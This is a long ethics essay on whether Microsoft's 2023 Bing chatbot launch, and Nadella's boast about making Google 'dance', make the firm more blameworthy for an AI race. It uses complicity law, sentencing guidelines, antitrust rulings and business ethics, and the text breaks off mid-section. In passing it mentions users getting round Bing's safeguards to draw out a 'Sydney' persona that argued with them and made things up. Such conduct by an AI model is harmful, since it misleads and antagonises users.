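# Deliberately provoking a rival into an AI race: does it increase a firm's blame?

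## What Nadella said in February 2023 and what he might be blamed for

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, which answered questions in conversation using a language model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In an interview the same day Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google, which dominated the search market. The remark is troubling to people who worry about an AI race, in which developers build or release systems faster than they otherwise would because rivals may get there first. Developers in a hurry may test less and release systems they do not yet understand. If rushing in this way is wrong, a firm that deliberately provokes a rival into it may be more to blame than one that only rushes its own work. But the firm may also be doing what every competitor does, or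 joining a race that no one in particular started.

### The companies and the product

Google then had about 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%, according to StatCounter figures reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023). Microsoft had spent billions of dollars challenging Google years earlier, with little effect. Even with its small share, Microsoft made $11 billion in revenue from search in the year before the launch, according to *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing*, a Financial Times report syndicated in The Irish Times.

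OpenAI supplied the model. Microsoft had first invested in the company in 2019, had put in about $3 billion by Bove's count, and in January 2023 announced a further deal worth $10 billion. The two firms did not deal at arm's length. In Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had once imagined handing over a finished model and leaving the product to Microsoft. In practice, he said, the companies had worked closely together at each step. So Microsoft cannot pass the launch off as its supplier's doing, though OpenAI remained a separate company with a product of its own, ChatGPT, on the market since November 2022. (The partnership has since loosened. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal interview, which ran also as Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, Nadella criticised a race in which a few companies capture most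 of the value.)

Microsoft's launch announcement (2023) described the new Bing's model as more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. The new Bing opened as a limited preview with a waiting list, and Microsoft planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks. The company also said its teams were working with OpenAI on safeguards against misinformation and harmful content. Three years later, Windows Latest's *Microsoft once said they will make Google dance* (2026) found that Bing's market share had hardly changed.

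### The statements of launch week

"A race starts today in terms of what you can expect," Nadella said on stage, GeekWire reported. He also promised, according to Stratechery, that Microsoft would move fast and try to bring out new things every day. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before, so Nadella's date gave Microsoft slightly too much credit for starting the race.

In the words after "today", Nadella was telling users what to expect from search engines, and companies can compete over search features without releasing anything too early. His "race" overlaps with an AI race as defined above, but someone could believe that one is happening and not the other.

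The line about dancing came a few hours later. In *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, an interview for the technology site The Verge, Patel asked whether challenging Google's most important product head-on would disturb a fairly calm relationship between the two companies. Nadella first said that he admired Google and respected its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and his team. He said Microsoft had brought some more competition to search that day, and that he had been waiting for it for 20 years. Then he called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped that Microsoft's innovation would make it want to come out and show that it could dance. He added, in the words Bove quotes, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

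Earlier in the same conversation, he had made a public-spirited case for competition, arguing that if several search engines shared the market more evenly, publishers would get traffic from more sources and advertisers would get better prices. He also told Patel that he started from how the market could grow and did not think of it as zero-sum. The interview as a whole is friendlier than the famous line. It is also odder, because Nadella hoped that Google would *want* to respond and then immediately claimed credit for making it respond.

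Nadella was blunter with the Financial Times. He said the gross margin of search was going to "drop forever", in an interview, according to El Cronista's Spanish edition of the report. Gross margin is revenue less the direct cost of providing the service. He said Microsoft could accept the drop because its profits from search were incremental, whereas Google had to "defend it all". He called the competition "asymmetric" and said he would accept lower earnings from search for a chance to take business from Google, The Irish Times reported.

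He made similar remarks in other interviews that week. He told Bloomberg, in an interview that TechCentral republished, that he found it exciting that Google "will have to innovate", and that this was good for users, publishers and advertisers. He told the journalist Joanna Stern that he needed only a few more users, while his competitor had to keep all of its users and margin.

A chief executive who explains strategy at a launch speaks for the firm, so these remarks can be treated as Microsoft's stated aim, though they may have been partly for show. Siegler, in *Bing When You're Winning*, reads them as part marketing and part hubris. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that Nadella himself spoke of "exuberance" later that year.

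### Why dearer searches hurt Google more

A written answer from a language model costs more to produce than a page of links. Microsoft's executives told investors this on launch day, in the *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), and Keith Weiss, a Morgan Stanley analyst on the call, mentioned a couple of cents per query. An invented example shows why Microsoft could welcome a cost that it also had to pay. In a market of 100 million searches a day, each search earns 3 cents of profit. A written answer adds 1 cent of cost, which cuts the profit to 2 cents.

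| | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a day | 93 million | 3 million |
| Daily profit at 3 cents a search | $2,790,000 | $90,000 |
| Daily profit at 2 cents a search | $1,860,000 | $60,000 |
| Searches needed to restore the old profit | 139.5 million | 4.5 million |

The extra cent costs Google $930,000 a day and Bing $30,000, which is a third of each firm's profit. The losses are proportionally equal, so the asymmetry comes from how much room each firm has to grow. Microsoft can make up its loss by winning 1.5 million searches from Google, or 1.5% of the market, but Google would need more searches than the market contains.

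Google could also decline to follow. It would then keep its 3 cents on every search that stayed and lose 3 cents on every search that went to Bing. On these numbers, declining costs Google less than following until it has lost 31 million searches, a third of its business. If 10 million go, Google is $300,000 a day worse off, and Microsoft, with 13 million searches at 2 cents each, earns $260,000 a day, almost three times its old profit. Microsoft therefore stood to gain whether or not Google responded, provided that enough users came. But margins across the whole market would fall lastingly only if Google also adopted the expensive answers (or lost most of its users), so Nadella's prediction to the Financial Times was largely a prediction about what Google would do.

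Microsoft gave investors a version of the same reasoning with figures. Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for its search business, told them that every percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer, said that each new user would add to gross margin even at the higher cost of serving them. She also expected the cost per query to fall with scale, as it had in earlier shifts of technology, so the squeeze on Google may have been more temporary than Nadella suggested when he said margins would drop "forever".

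### Haste at Microsoft, haste at Google, and the race itself

Suppose that racing is wrong, at least where the haste adds to the danger. Someone might then blame Microsoft for any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

One possible reason for blame is Microsoft's own haste, for which it is responsible no matter who started the race. Bass (2023) reported on launch day that Microsoft was trying to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers. Hood told investors that a company with a small market share can experiment and ship new features very quickly. When Patel suggested that a small share let Microsoft take risks that Google could not, Nadella replied that he did not approach it that way. Soon after the launch, users got around the safeguards and brought out a persona known as "Sydney", which argued with them and made things up. Windows Latest recounts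 how Microsoft patched the product in response.

Some facts count in Microsoft's favor. It began with a limited preview, and Nadella used the occasion to talk about AI that respects human preferences and societal norms (O'Brien 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*). He said he had first seen the model in the summer of 2022, so the company had some months to work on it. Speed and early faults also do not amount to racing by themselves, since plenty of firms release flawed products quickly when they have no rival. The test is whether Microsoft would have waited longer if nobody else could have released a similar product first, and Nadella's remarks about speed do not settle that.

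A firm that did hurry can offer the obvious defence that its rivals would otherwise have beaten it. That defence looks weaker if the firm itself provoked those rivals into racing. It is then a contrived excuse, meaning one that relies on conditions created by the person making it.

Causing Google's haste is a separate charge. Induced racing is haste in a rival's conduct that a firm brought about, so the charge requires that Google released or built faster than it otherwise would have, and that it did so because of Microsoft. Nadella's remarks cannot establish either fact. They may establish provocation, meaning conduct meant to make another party respond in a certain way, where that party remains free not to. The firm that does this is the provoker, and the firm it provokes is the rival. Provocation can fail. If Google had not responded to the new Bing, Microsoft would still have provoked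 it, but there would have been no induced racing.

The words "meant to" in that definition separate intended effects from foreseen ones. An intended effect is the agent's aim or a means to it, while a foreseen effect is one the agent expects but does not need for the plan. A dentist who drills a tooth intends the repair and only foresees the pain, since the treatment would work just as well if the patient felt nothing. Microsoft may have wanted Google to hurry, or it may equally have wanted Google's users and expected the hurry as a by-product. Nadella publicly hoped that Google would "dance", but he did not say he wanted it to respond carelessly, which would be a different intention.

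The largest charge is that Microsoft is to blame for the existence of the race, meaning that without its conduct the leading developers would not have been racing, or would have been racing much less. Nadella invited this charge by saying "A race starts today", but he could have been announcing a race that was already under way, since ChatGPT had been public for more than two months. The charge covers the haste of OpenAI and every other developer that hurried because the others did, as well as Google's.

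These charges can be true independently of one another. If Microsoft had tested its chatbot for two more years, released an excellent product and made the same boast, and Google had then rushed out a poor reply, Microsoft would not have raced, but it would have induced Google to. Microsoft might instead have released the chatbot half-tested, out of fear that Google would be first, while Google carried on as before. Only Microsoft would then have rushed. In both cases, other firms might have kept the wider race going anyway.

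### Author of the race, or a worse participant in it

The claim that provoking a rival makes a firm a principal is easily confused with the claim that provocation is an aggravating factor. Both terms come from criminal law, where they have fairly settled meanings.

A principal commits the wrong himself. An accomplice answers for another person's wrong because he encouraged or helped it. The man who breaks into a house is a principal in the burglary, and the friend who lends him a ladder, knowing what it is for, is an accomplice. An aggravating factor makes a wrong more blameworthy without changing which wrong it is. A burglar who chose the house because its owner was old and frail has still committed only burglary, but he deserves a heavier sentence.

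Launching a search engine is not a crime, so "principal" is used loosely here to mean a firm that brought about the AI race rather than merely took part in it. If Microsoft is a principal, it must also answer for Google's haste, and perhaps for the race as a whole. Treating the provocation as an aggravating factor adds nothing to what Microsoft must answer for, but it makes Microsoft's own racing worse because the aim was to draw Google in.

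The two claims also need different evidence. If Google had ignored Bing, nobody could call Microsoft the author of Google's haste, because there would have been none. The aggravation claim could survive, because Microsoft's aim would have been the same. If instead Nadella had said nothing and wanted only a few more users, but Google had panicked anyway, a critic who thinks that causing a rival's haste is enough for authorship could still blame Microsoft for it. A critic whose argument depends entirely on a wish to provoke would have no case.

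Each claim also has its own weak point. The aggravation claim depends on Microsoft having done something wrong that the boast to The Verge could make worse. If Microsoft took all proper care over Bing and would have launched on the same day without any competitor, the boast made nothing worse, however unattractive it was. The authorship claim has to account for the fact that Google's own executives decided what Google would release and when. Someone who can't account for this may instead call Microsoft an accomplice, responsible for encouraging Google's haste. But that charge works only if Google's haste was itself wrong. A critic who excuses Google because Microsoft left it little choice therefore can't call Microsoft an accomplice, and has to argue that it was a principal.

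## The case that a firm which provokes a race is a principal in it

Most firms that hurry in an AI race can say they are responding to someone else. They launch early because a rival is about to launch, and they would have taken longer with less competition. A firm that deliberately provokes a rival can't say this so easily, because it set out to make the rival respond. The case for treating it as a principal has four steps.

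A firm that provokes a race counts on its rival's haste as part of its own plan, whereas a firm that merely keeps up treats that haste as something to cope with. The best evidence against Microsoft on this point is Nadella's forecast about search margins, which largely depended on Google following.

The provoker also acts first, while both firms could still hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google expects to earn 10 if both firms take their time, and 8 if it alone hurries, because a faulty product would damage its trusted brand. It expects 4 if Microsoft alone hurries and 6 if both do. Google will wait as long as Microsoft waits, since 10 is more than 8, and hurry as soon as Microsoft does, since 6 is more than 4. In a market like this, the firm that moves first deprives the other of the chance to go slowly without losing money by it. If Google expected 11 instead of 8 from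 hurrying alone, it would have hurried anyway, and Microsoft's going first would matter much less.

A firm that provokes a race also expects its rival to respond, so it can't claim to be surprised, the way a laboratory might if it published a paper and competitors rushed to turn the idea into a product.

Finally, a firm that boasts of having made its rival move has said that the move was partly its own doing. The boast does not cause the rival's haste, but the firm will struggle to disown the move if things go badly.

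Each of these four conditions is common and mostly harmless by itself. The first carmaker to sell an electric model acts first, any competent analyst can expect a competitor to respond, and executives often claim credit for things they had no part in. The argument is that the four together make the rival's haste the provoker's own act, carried out through the rival. A firm that merely keeps up meets none of them. Microsoft fits only in part. Nadella plainly hoped for a response and claimed credit for one, but ChatGPT was already public, so it is doubtful that Microsoft went first.

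### Principals and accomplices in criminal law

In criminal law, someone who talks a responsible adult into a crime is normally an accomplice. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner uses the example of a man who pays a hitman to kill an enemy. Gardner accepts that the client causes the killing, but holds that only the hitman is the killer, because calling the client the killer would deny that the hitman is responsible for his own act. An accomplice, on this view, makes a difference to the world through a principal.

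The law makes an exception when the person who performs the act is an innocent instrument. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Aggravating and Mitigating Role Adjustments* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a case in which an attorney sent federal investigators a letter containing his client's false statements. The attorney apparently did not know they were false, so the court did not count him as a participant in the crime. A client who uses an unwitting lawyer in this way has no guilty principal to assist, so the law can treat the client as the principal.

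American federal law covers both situations in section 2 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Principals* (2011). Anyone who commits a federal offence, or who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" one, is punishable as a principal. So is anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if he or another person performed it directly. According to the notes to the section, this second rule reaches people who work through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". Until 1951 the first rule said that a helper *is* a principal. Congress then inserted the words "punishable as", which make the helper liable to the same punishment without implying that he played the same part.

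Google's executives knew what they were releasing and could have released it later, so Google was not an innocent instrument. If their haste was wrong, Google committed the wrong, and in the legal sense Microsoft could at most be an accomplice to it. A critic of Microsoft can concede this without conceding that Microsoft is less to blame, because someone who induces a crime can face the same sentence as the person who commits it.

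The looser claim, that Microsoft was a principal in the race, might still be true if the wrong is described differently. Gardner points out that some wrongs, such as killing, can't be committed through another wrongdoer. But if the wrong were "acting with fatal consequences", someone who hires a hitman would commit it as a principal, because hiring him has fatal consequences. Releasing Google's product too early is like killing, because only Google can do it. But Microsoft could itself make the whole field more hurried, partly through its effect on Google, so that wrong is like acting with fatal consequences.

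The claim is therefore strongest when the wrong is bringing about a race, rather than any particular firm's release. But that definition is too broad, because it also covers a careful firm whose excellent product frightened its rivals into racing. The critic has to say that the wrong is bringing about a race *deliberately*, and then show that Microsoft did so. Showing that Microsoft induced Google and that Google's response alarmed everyone else won't be enough. On Gardner's account, a person can't induce a wrong through another inducer, so if anyone is answerable as inducer for the later firms' haste, it is Google.

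### Being part of a wrong and contributing to one

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) gives a detailed, non-legal way to classify people involved in the same wrong. Chiara Lepora is a doctor who has worked with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher. One of their main cases is the aid organisations in the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The militias responsible for the genocide hid among the refugees and diverted the aid.

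Lepora and Goodin distinguish co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong itself, from contributors, whose acts help cause it from outside. In their account of the camps, the wrong was the use of refugees as a human shield. The militia leaders who used them this way were co-principals, and the government of Zaire, which let the militias cross its border with heavy weapons, was a contributor. Their summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), adds that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome, whereas a contributor can be more or less complicit.

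Google's haste consists of what Google did, so Microsoft is only a contributor to that wrong. But the race consists of several firms hurrying at once, so a firm that hurries is part of the race and might count as a co-principal in it. Lepora and Goodin make a similar point about the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. Hundreds of pilots took part and each added very little, but together their actions made up the firebombing.

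That result doesn't help the critic much. It applies equally to a firm that merely keeps up, so it makes every racer a principal and doesn't single out the provoker. It may not even apply to the racers. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, the types of co-principal are full joint wrongdoers, co-operators, conspirators and colluders, and all of them involve a common plan. Unlike the Dresden pilots, who shared a plan, Microsoft and Google were planning against each other.

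### Grading Microsoft's contribution

If the account is to single out the provoker, it has to do so by grading contributors. Lepora and Goodin make a contributor's blame depend on the badness of the wrong, the contributor's responsibility for his own act, the extent of his contribution, and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes this as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

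Responsibility appears in both terms, so someone who had no choice, or could not have known what he was contributing to, bears no blame. A contributor who wanted something quite different from the wrongdoer can still be to blame, because shared purpose appears only in the second term.

**Badness.** How bad Google's haste was matters here, not how much Google was to blame for it. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. A critic can therefore excuse Google, on the ground that Microsoft left it little choice, without calling Microsoft a principal. The difficulty arises only for a critic who thinks Google was right to hurry, since Google would then have done no wrong for Microsoft to contribute to.

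To be responsible, the contributor must act voluntarily. He must also know, or be in a position where he could and should have known, both that he is contributing and that what he contributes to is wrong. Microsoft launched voluntarily, and after Nadella's boast it can hardly deny knowing that the launch might affect Google. It is less clear whether Microsoft knew that Google would respond *carelessly*, but a company building safeguards into its own chatbot could and should have known what might happen if a competitor skimped on them.

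**Essentiality and centrality.** An act is definitely essential if the wrong could not have happened without it. Microsoft's Bing launch was potentially but not definitely essential, because Google might have hurried only in response to Bing, or ChatGPT alone might have been enough. Centrality measures how much of the wrong's total probability depends on the contributor's act. The real figures are unknown, but suppose that, just before the launch, there was a 60% chance that Google would rush, made up of a 45% chance that it would rush only if Microsoft launched and a 15% chance that ChatGPT would be enough. The launch's centrality would then be 45/60, or three quarters. If the 45% and 15% were swapped, it would be one quarter.

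Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what people could expect at the time, so they can assess Microsoft's conduct without knowing what Google did next. Gardner disagrees, because he thinks encouragement that has no effect on the principal is only a failed attempt at complicity, though it may still be wrong. He also separates inducing a wrong from merely assisting it. An induced wrong would not have happened without the inducement, whereas a burglar who borrows a ladder might have got in anyway. The critic of Microsoft alleges inducement, which is a more serious charge than assistance and a harder one to prove.

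A contribution to a wrong counts for less when many choices still lie between the two. Google's executives had to decide whether to respond, what to release and how soon, which reduces Microsoft's share. A contribution counts for more when it can't be undone. Even if Microsoft had withdrawn its limited preview, it had already demonstrated that a search engine could answer in conversation. Timing matters too. Google announced Bard a day before Microsoft's launch, so the launch itself could only affect what Google did next, though Microsoft might have influenced the announcement if Google saw the launch coming.

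Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who plan a wrong from people who follow the plan, and they ask how closely the parties adjust to one another in carrying it out. Microsoft neither wrote Google's plan nor followed it. The two companies no doubt watched each other closely, but they did so to win. On these factors, Microsoft's contribution looks slight.

The account is built for helpers, who fit their conduct around somebody else's plan. None of its factors seems to quite capture the first step in the case against the provoker, which was that a provoker uses somebody else's conduct as part of its own plan. It would be reasonable to add a factor for this, because a person who relies on another's wrong for his own ends seems at least as bad as one who helps with it.

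Shared purpose adds little to Microsoft's blame. Microsoft wanted to take some of Google's search business and Google wanted to defend it, so the two firms had little in common beyond a wish that Google should respond.

On this account, Microsoft is responsible for contributing to whatever haste there was at Google, and its contribution could be anywhere from modest to large. A firm that merely kept up may also have added to the pressure on Google, and it would differ from Microsoft only in degree.

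### Heavier sentences for leaders

Criminal sentencing offers one model for grading blame. American federal judges consult guidelines that give each offence a numerical level, adjust the level for the circumstances, and convert the result into a range of months in prison. Section 3B1.1 raises the level for people who led the crime, and Section 3B1.2 lowers it for those who were substantially less culpable than the average participant. The table shows the effect, under the manual in force since November 2025, on a defendant who starts at level 20 and has little or no criminal record.

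| Role in the offence | Change in level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser or leader, five or more participants or otherwise extensive | +4 | 51–63 |
| Manager or supervisor, same scale | +3 | 46–57 |
| Any of these roles in a smaller crime | +2 | 41–51 |
| Average participant | 0 | 33–41 |
| Minor participant | −2 | 27–33 |
| Between minor and minimal | −3 | 24–30 |
| Minimal participant | −4 | 21–27 |

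All of these people may be guilty of the same offence, but the leader's sentencing range is more than twice the minimal participant's. In an opinion on FindLaw, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit explains that the increase for managers reflects their greater contribution and culpability. A critic of Microsoft could similarly argue that although every firm that hurried did wrong, the firm that set out to make another hurry did worse.

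The comparison depends on who else is in the group. In 2026, Criminal Legal News' *First Circuit Clarifies Mitigating Role Analysis* reported that an appeals court had set aside a drug courier's sentence because the trial judge left other participants in the shipment out of the comparison. Microsoft may look like the leader when compared only with Google, but it looks more like one of several when OpenAI is included.

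### Microsoft did not control Google

A serious objection to borrowing the rule about leaders is that Microsoft did not organise Google's work, give it orders or share out the proceeds. In a drug case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2022), prosecutors relied on that court's rule that the increase for managers is meant for people who had "some degree of control or organizational authority" over a subordinate. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's guide cites a decision for the point that most appeals courts refuse the increase where the parties were only buyer and seller at arm's length. Microsoft and Google had an even weaker connection, since they were not trading with each other in this matter. Under the official commentary to section 3B1.1, the increase also does not apply to someone who merely suggests committing the offence.

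So Microsoft was not a leader in the guidelines' sense. But section 3B1.1 covers only one way of making an offence worse, and others don't require control over anyone. A burglar, for example, makes his offence worse by picking a frail victim. In an example from Lepora and Goodin, someone drowns off a crowded beach. Every competent swimmer who did nothing may be to blame, but the lifeguard on duty is more to blame because rescuing people was his job.

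Starting a race can increase blame in a similar way. If a driver at a red light revs his engine and grins at the driver in the next lane until they both speed off, most people would think worse of him, even though he has no authority over the other driver, who could have stayed where he was. They would have two good reasons. Nobody pressured him to race, so he lacks an excuse that the other driver may partly have, and he also pressured the other driver.

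The second reason also explains why a provoker can be worse than someone who merely suggests a crime. A suggestion leaves the listener's other options much as they were. In the invented market above, by contrast, Google can still choose to go slowly, but Microsoft's launch means it can earn only 4 by doing so instead of 10.

However, the driver at the lights started the race, and Microsoft probably didn't. A closer comparison would be a driver who joins a race already under way and goads one more car into it. He can be blamed for trying to make the race bigger, though not for starting it, and that attempt makes his own speeding worse even if the other driver ignores him.

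### Principal, aggravated participant, or both

A firm that deliberately started a race when none was under way could be blamed on two grounds. Starting the race would be a wrong of its own, which would make the firm a principal in it, in a loose sense. If the firm also rushed its own product, that haste would be worse because it was meant to draw others in.

Microsoft was not a principal in Google's haste, because Google was neither innocent nor an instrument. Microsoft may have been a principal in the race because its own haste was part of the race, but the same is true of every other firm that hurried. To single out Microsoft as the firm that started the race, a critic would have to show that the leading developers were not already racing in early February 2023, and the earlier release of ChatGPT makes that hard to believe.

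The most defensible claim is that Microsoft took part in the race and is more to blame for its part because it tried to provoke Google. This requires that Microsoft wrongly rushed its own launch and meant to draw Google into doing the same. It doesn't require Microsoft to have been first, to have controlled Google, or to have succeeded. If Google wrongly rushed because of Bing, Microsoft also bears some blame for contributing to that, even if it was careful with its own product.

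## The case that forcing a rival to respond is ordinary competition

A defender of Microsoft would reject the comparison with the driver at the red light. Street racing does nobody any good, whereas markets exist so that firms will respond to one another. If a bakery starts opening at six, the bakery across the road can open earlier, bake better bread or lose customers, and people who want an early breakfast gain whichever it chooses. Provocation can also be justified, as when protesters provoke the authorities to expose an injustice. On this view, Nadella was describing a challenger's job, though more boastfully than most executives do.

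John Stuart Mill gave a classic version of the argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's losses, but that the losers have no right to protection from this kind of suffering. In his view, society should step in only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Microsoft launched a product and talked about it, and used none of these against Google.

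The defence is stronger when the rival is dominant. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life, meaning that a firm without serious competitors can stop trying hard while its customers put up with the result. A defender can say that the calm Patel worried about had done little for people who search the web.

Someone defending the challenger can even approve of its wish to provoke Google. Since nearly everyone used Google, most people would get a better search engine only if Google improved or they switched. A challenger who hoped Google would do nothing would be hoping that most users kept a worse product for longer.

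### Nadella's claims of benefit

The evidence for Nadella's claim that users, publishers and advertisers would all benefit differs from group to group.

TechCentral reported that he promised users the biggest leap ever in the relevance of search results. He was promoting a product, but users could test the claim themselves and go back to Google if they disagreed.

The promise to advertisers was vaguer. The day after the launch, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi told Fortune (2023) that the company did not yet know what the ideal ad in a chat-style search engine would look like. Because Microsoft had kept the project secret, it didn't start discussing the new format with ad agencies until after the unveiling. Advertisers might still pay less if two strong search engines competed for their money, but that benefit would come from the competition rather than the merits of the new Bing.

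Publishers had the most reason to doubt the extra traffic he had predicted, because readers have less need to visit a page when the search engine has already answered their question. By autumn many popular websites had blocked GPTBot, the program OpenAI uses to collect text from the web. According to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft CEO*, publishers feared that AI companies would train on their work and profit from it without paying.

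### The Google search case

The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally monopolised online search. Nylen reports in *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search* that Google paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year under contracts that made its search engine the default on their devices. The contracts blocked rivals from the best ways of reaching users. Mehta also cited a 2020 Google study indicating that the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse, which illustrates Hicks's quiet life.

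In October 2023, Nadella testified that users have little real choice about defaults, and he denied that AI had dramatically changed Bing's market share (Naishadham, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*). He had given The Verge a very different account in February, but as a witness for the government's case he had a reason to stress how hard the market was to change.

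Google blamed Microsoft for Bing's weakness. In the post *Key takeaways from the Search trial*, Mulholland (2023), a Google vice president, cited Nadella's testimony that Bing's share of searches was only "in the teens" on Windows, where Microsoft chooses the default. Nadella had also confirmed that Microsoft had the resources to invest more in search and hadn't done so. Judge Mehta still ruled against Google. But if Google was even partly right, Microsoft had for years done too little to challenge Google in search before it claimed credit for challenging it.

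In September 2025, Mehta decided what Google must do about the violation. By then, generative AI had become central to the case. No witness at the 2023 trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Mehta found the AI field highly competitive, with plenty of capital, new entrants, and models that kept overtaking one another by small margins. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

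These findings affected the outcome. Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but he let it go on paying for default placement, partly because AI companies now had enough money and technology to compete for those placements. He also cited a study that modelled making Bing the default on desktop browsers. In the model, Google's share fell significantly, but users lost a lot overall because many who preferred Google never bothered to switch back. This result favours the kind of challenge Microsoft made in 2023, when it asked users to switch because its product was better.

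A defender can therefore say that AI put Google under pressure that conventional search engines had not. But Microsoft can't take most of the credit. OpenAI's own estimate for December 2024 gave ChatGPT about 85% of American chatbot use and Google's Gemini 7%, while Microsoft's Copilot shared the last few points with Perplexity, a smaller company. Mehta found that no existing rival had taken share from Google in search itself. Google's AI Overviews, which put a written summary above the links, may even have strengthened its position, since American searches rose by 1.5 to 2% after their introduction. Users may well have benefited, but provoking a dominant firm into improving can leave it more dominant. According to Search Engine Land, Nadella testified in 2023 that AI might make it harder to catch up in search. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*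 criticizes Mehta's ruling on related grounds, arguing that Google is exceptionally well placed to use its search monopoly to dominate generative AI as well.

Google has appealed, arguing in its brief that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments. The court has scheduled argument for January 2027, according to Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*. The August 2024 finding stands until the court rules.

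"Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," Google's lawyers argue in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). A defender of Microsoft can rely on the same principle, because if it protects Google's success, it also protects Microsoft's attempt to end that success.

Competition law may discourage firms from agreeing to slow down. A lawsuit filed in 2026 accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to hold back the technology, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and competition law doesn't stop a single firm from testing its own product for longer. Antitrust law covers harm to competition, so a firm can comply with it and still release a product that is dangerous to everyone else. The defence therefore needs an ethical argument as well as a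 legal one.

### Heath's licence to compete

Companies routinely treat each other in ways that would look bad between neighbours. They try to take each other's customers and are pleased when a competitor stumbles. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath argues that this behaviour needs a justification, and that it is justified by how competition benefits everyone else.

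The justification draws on a theorem in economics. Under strict conditions, firms that pursue profit will bring about an efficient outcome, one where no change could make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. Buyers must know what they are buying, no firm may be large enough to set prices, and no product may harm people outside the trade. When a condition fails, which economists call a market failure, a firm can make money without doing any good. For example, a factory that dumps waste in a river saves money on disposal but harms the people downstream.

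Heath concludes that firms may compete hard only where the justification for doing so holds. Managers may pursue profit, but not by exploiting market failures. Several of the rules he derives from this are relevant to Microsoft. Firms should compete only through price and quality, minimize harm to outsiders, reduce the gap between what they know and what their customers know, and not oppose regulation that corrects market failures.

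Microsoft's launch mostly satisfies these rules. Offering a search engine that answers in conversation is competing on quality, and accepting a lower margin is close to competing on price. Another of Heath's rules forbids using profits from one business to drive competitors out of another. Microsoft could afford lower earnings from search partly because it earned so much elsewhere, but with 3% of the search market, it could not have driven out Google.

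A deeper difficulty is that real markets never satisfy all the conditions at once. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition fails, meeting more of the others can make things worse. Suppose a monopolist sells a polluting fuel at a high price. Breaking up the monopoly lowers the price, so people burn more fuel and the air gets dirtier.

Something similar may apply to AI. A dominant company can hold back a technology it doesn't yet trust without losing many customers. A challenger who makes waiting riskier takes away some of the company's caution along with some of its laziness. The antitrust rulings show that search needed more competition, but they can't show that more competition was worth any loss of care.

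### Applbaum's objection

Arthur Applbaum, a political theorist at Harvard, is more suspicious of the claim that a professional role allows people to act against others. His *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) examines this claim as made by lawyers, politicians and others. One of his main examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who could say he was doing his job both when he worked for the king and when he later executed the king for the revolutionaries.

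Applbaum replies that a role cannot, by itself, make it permissible to treat people in ways that would otherwise wrong them. He also rejects attempts to justify the act by describing it in kinder words. A lawyer who misleads a jury may correctly call it advocacy, but is still misleading the jury. Similarly, "we were competing" may accurately describe what Microsoft did, but it doesn't cancel other true descriptions, such as "we pressed a company to release something before it was ready".

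Microsoft still needs no special permission to take Google's users, because anyone may offer a better product, whether or not they run a company, and Google has no right to keep them. Applbaum also accepts that players in a game can consent to moves against them that would otherwise be wrong, as boxers do when they step into the ring. Google chose to enter the market and has done very well under its rules, but a man about whom a chatbot invents a criminal record didn't choose to take part.

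### A price cut and a shortened safety review

Heath and Applbaum both draw attention to who is made worse off by a competitive move. Suppose that Microsoft's challenge leads Google either to cut its advertising prices or to shorten the safety review of a new chatbot. Press reports in early 2023 suggested that Google was shortening such reviews for some of its AI products.

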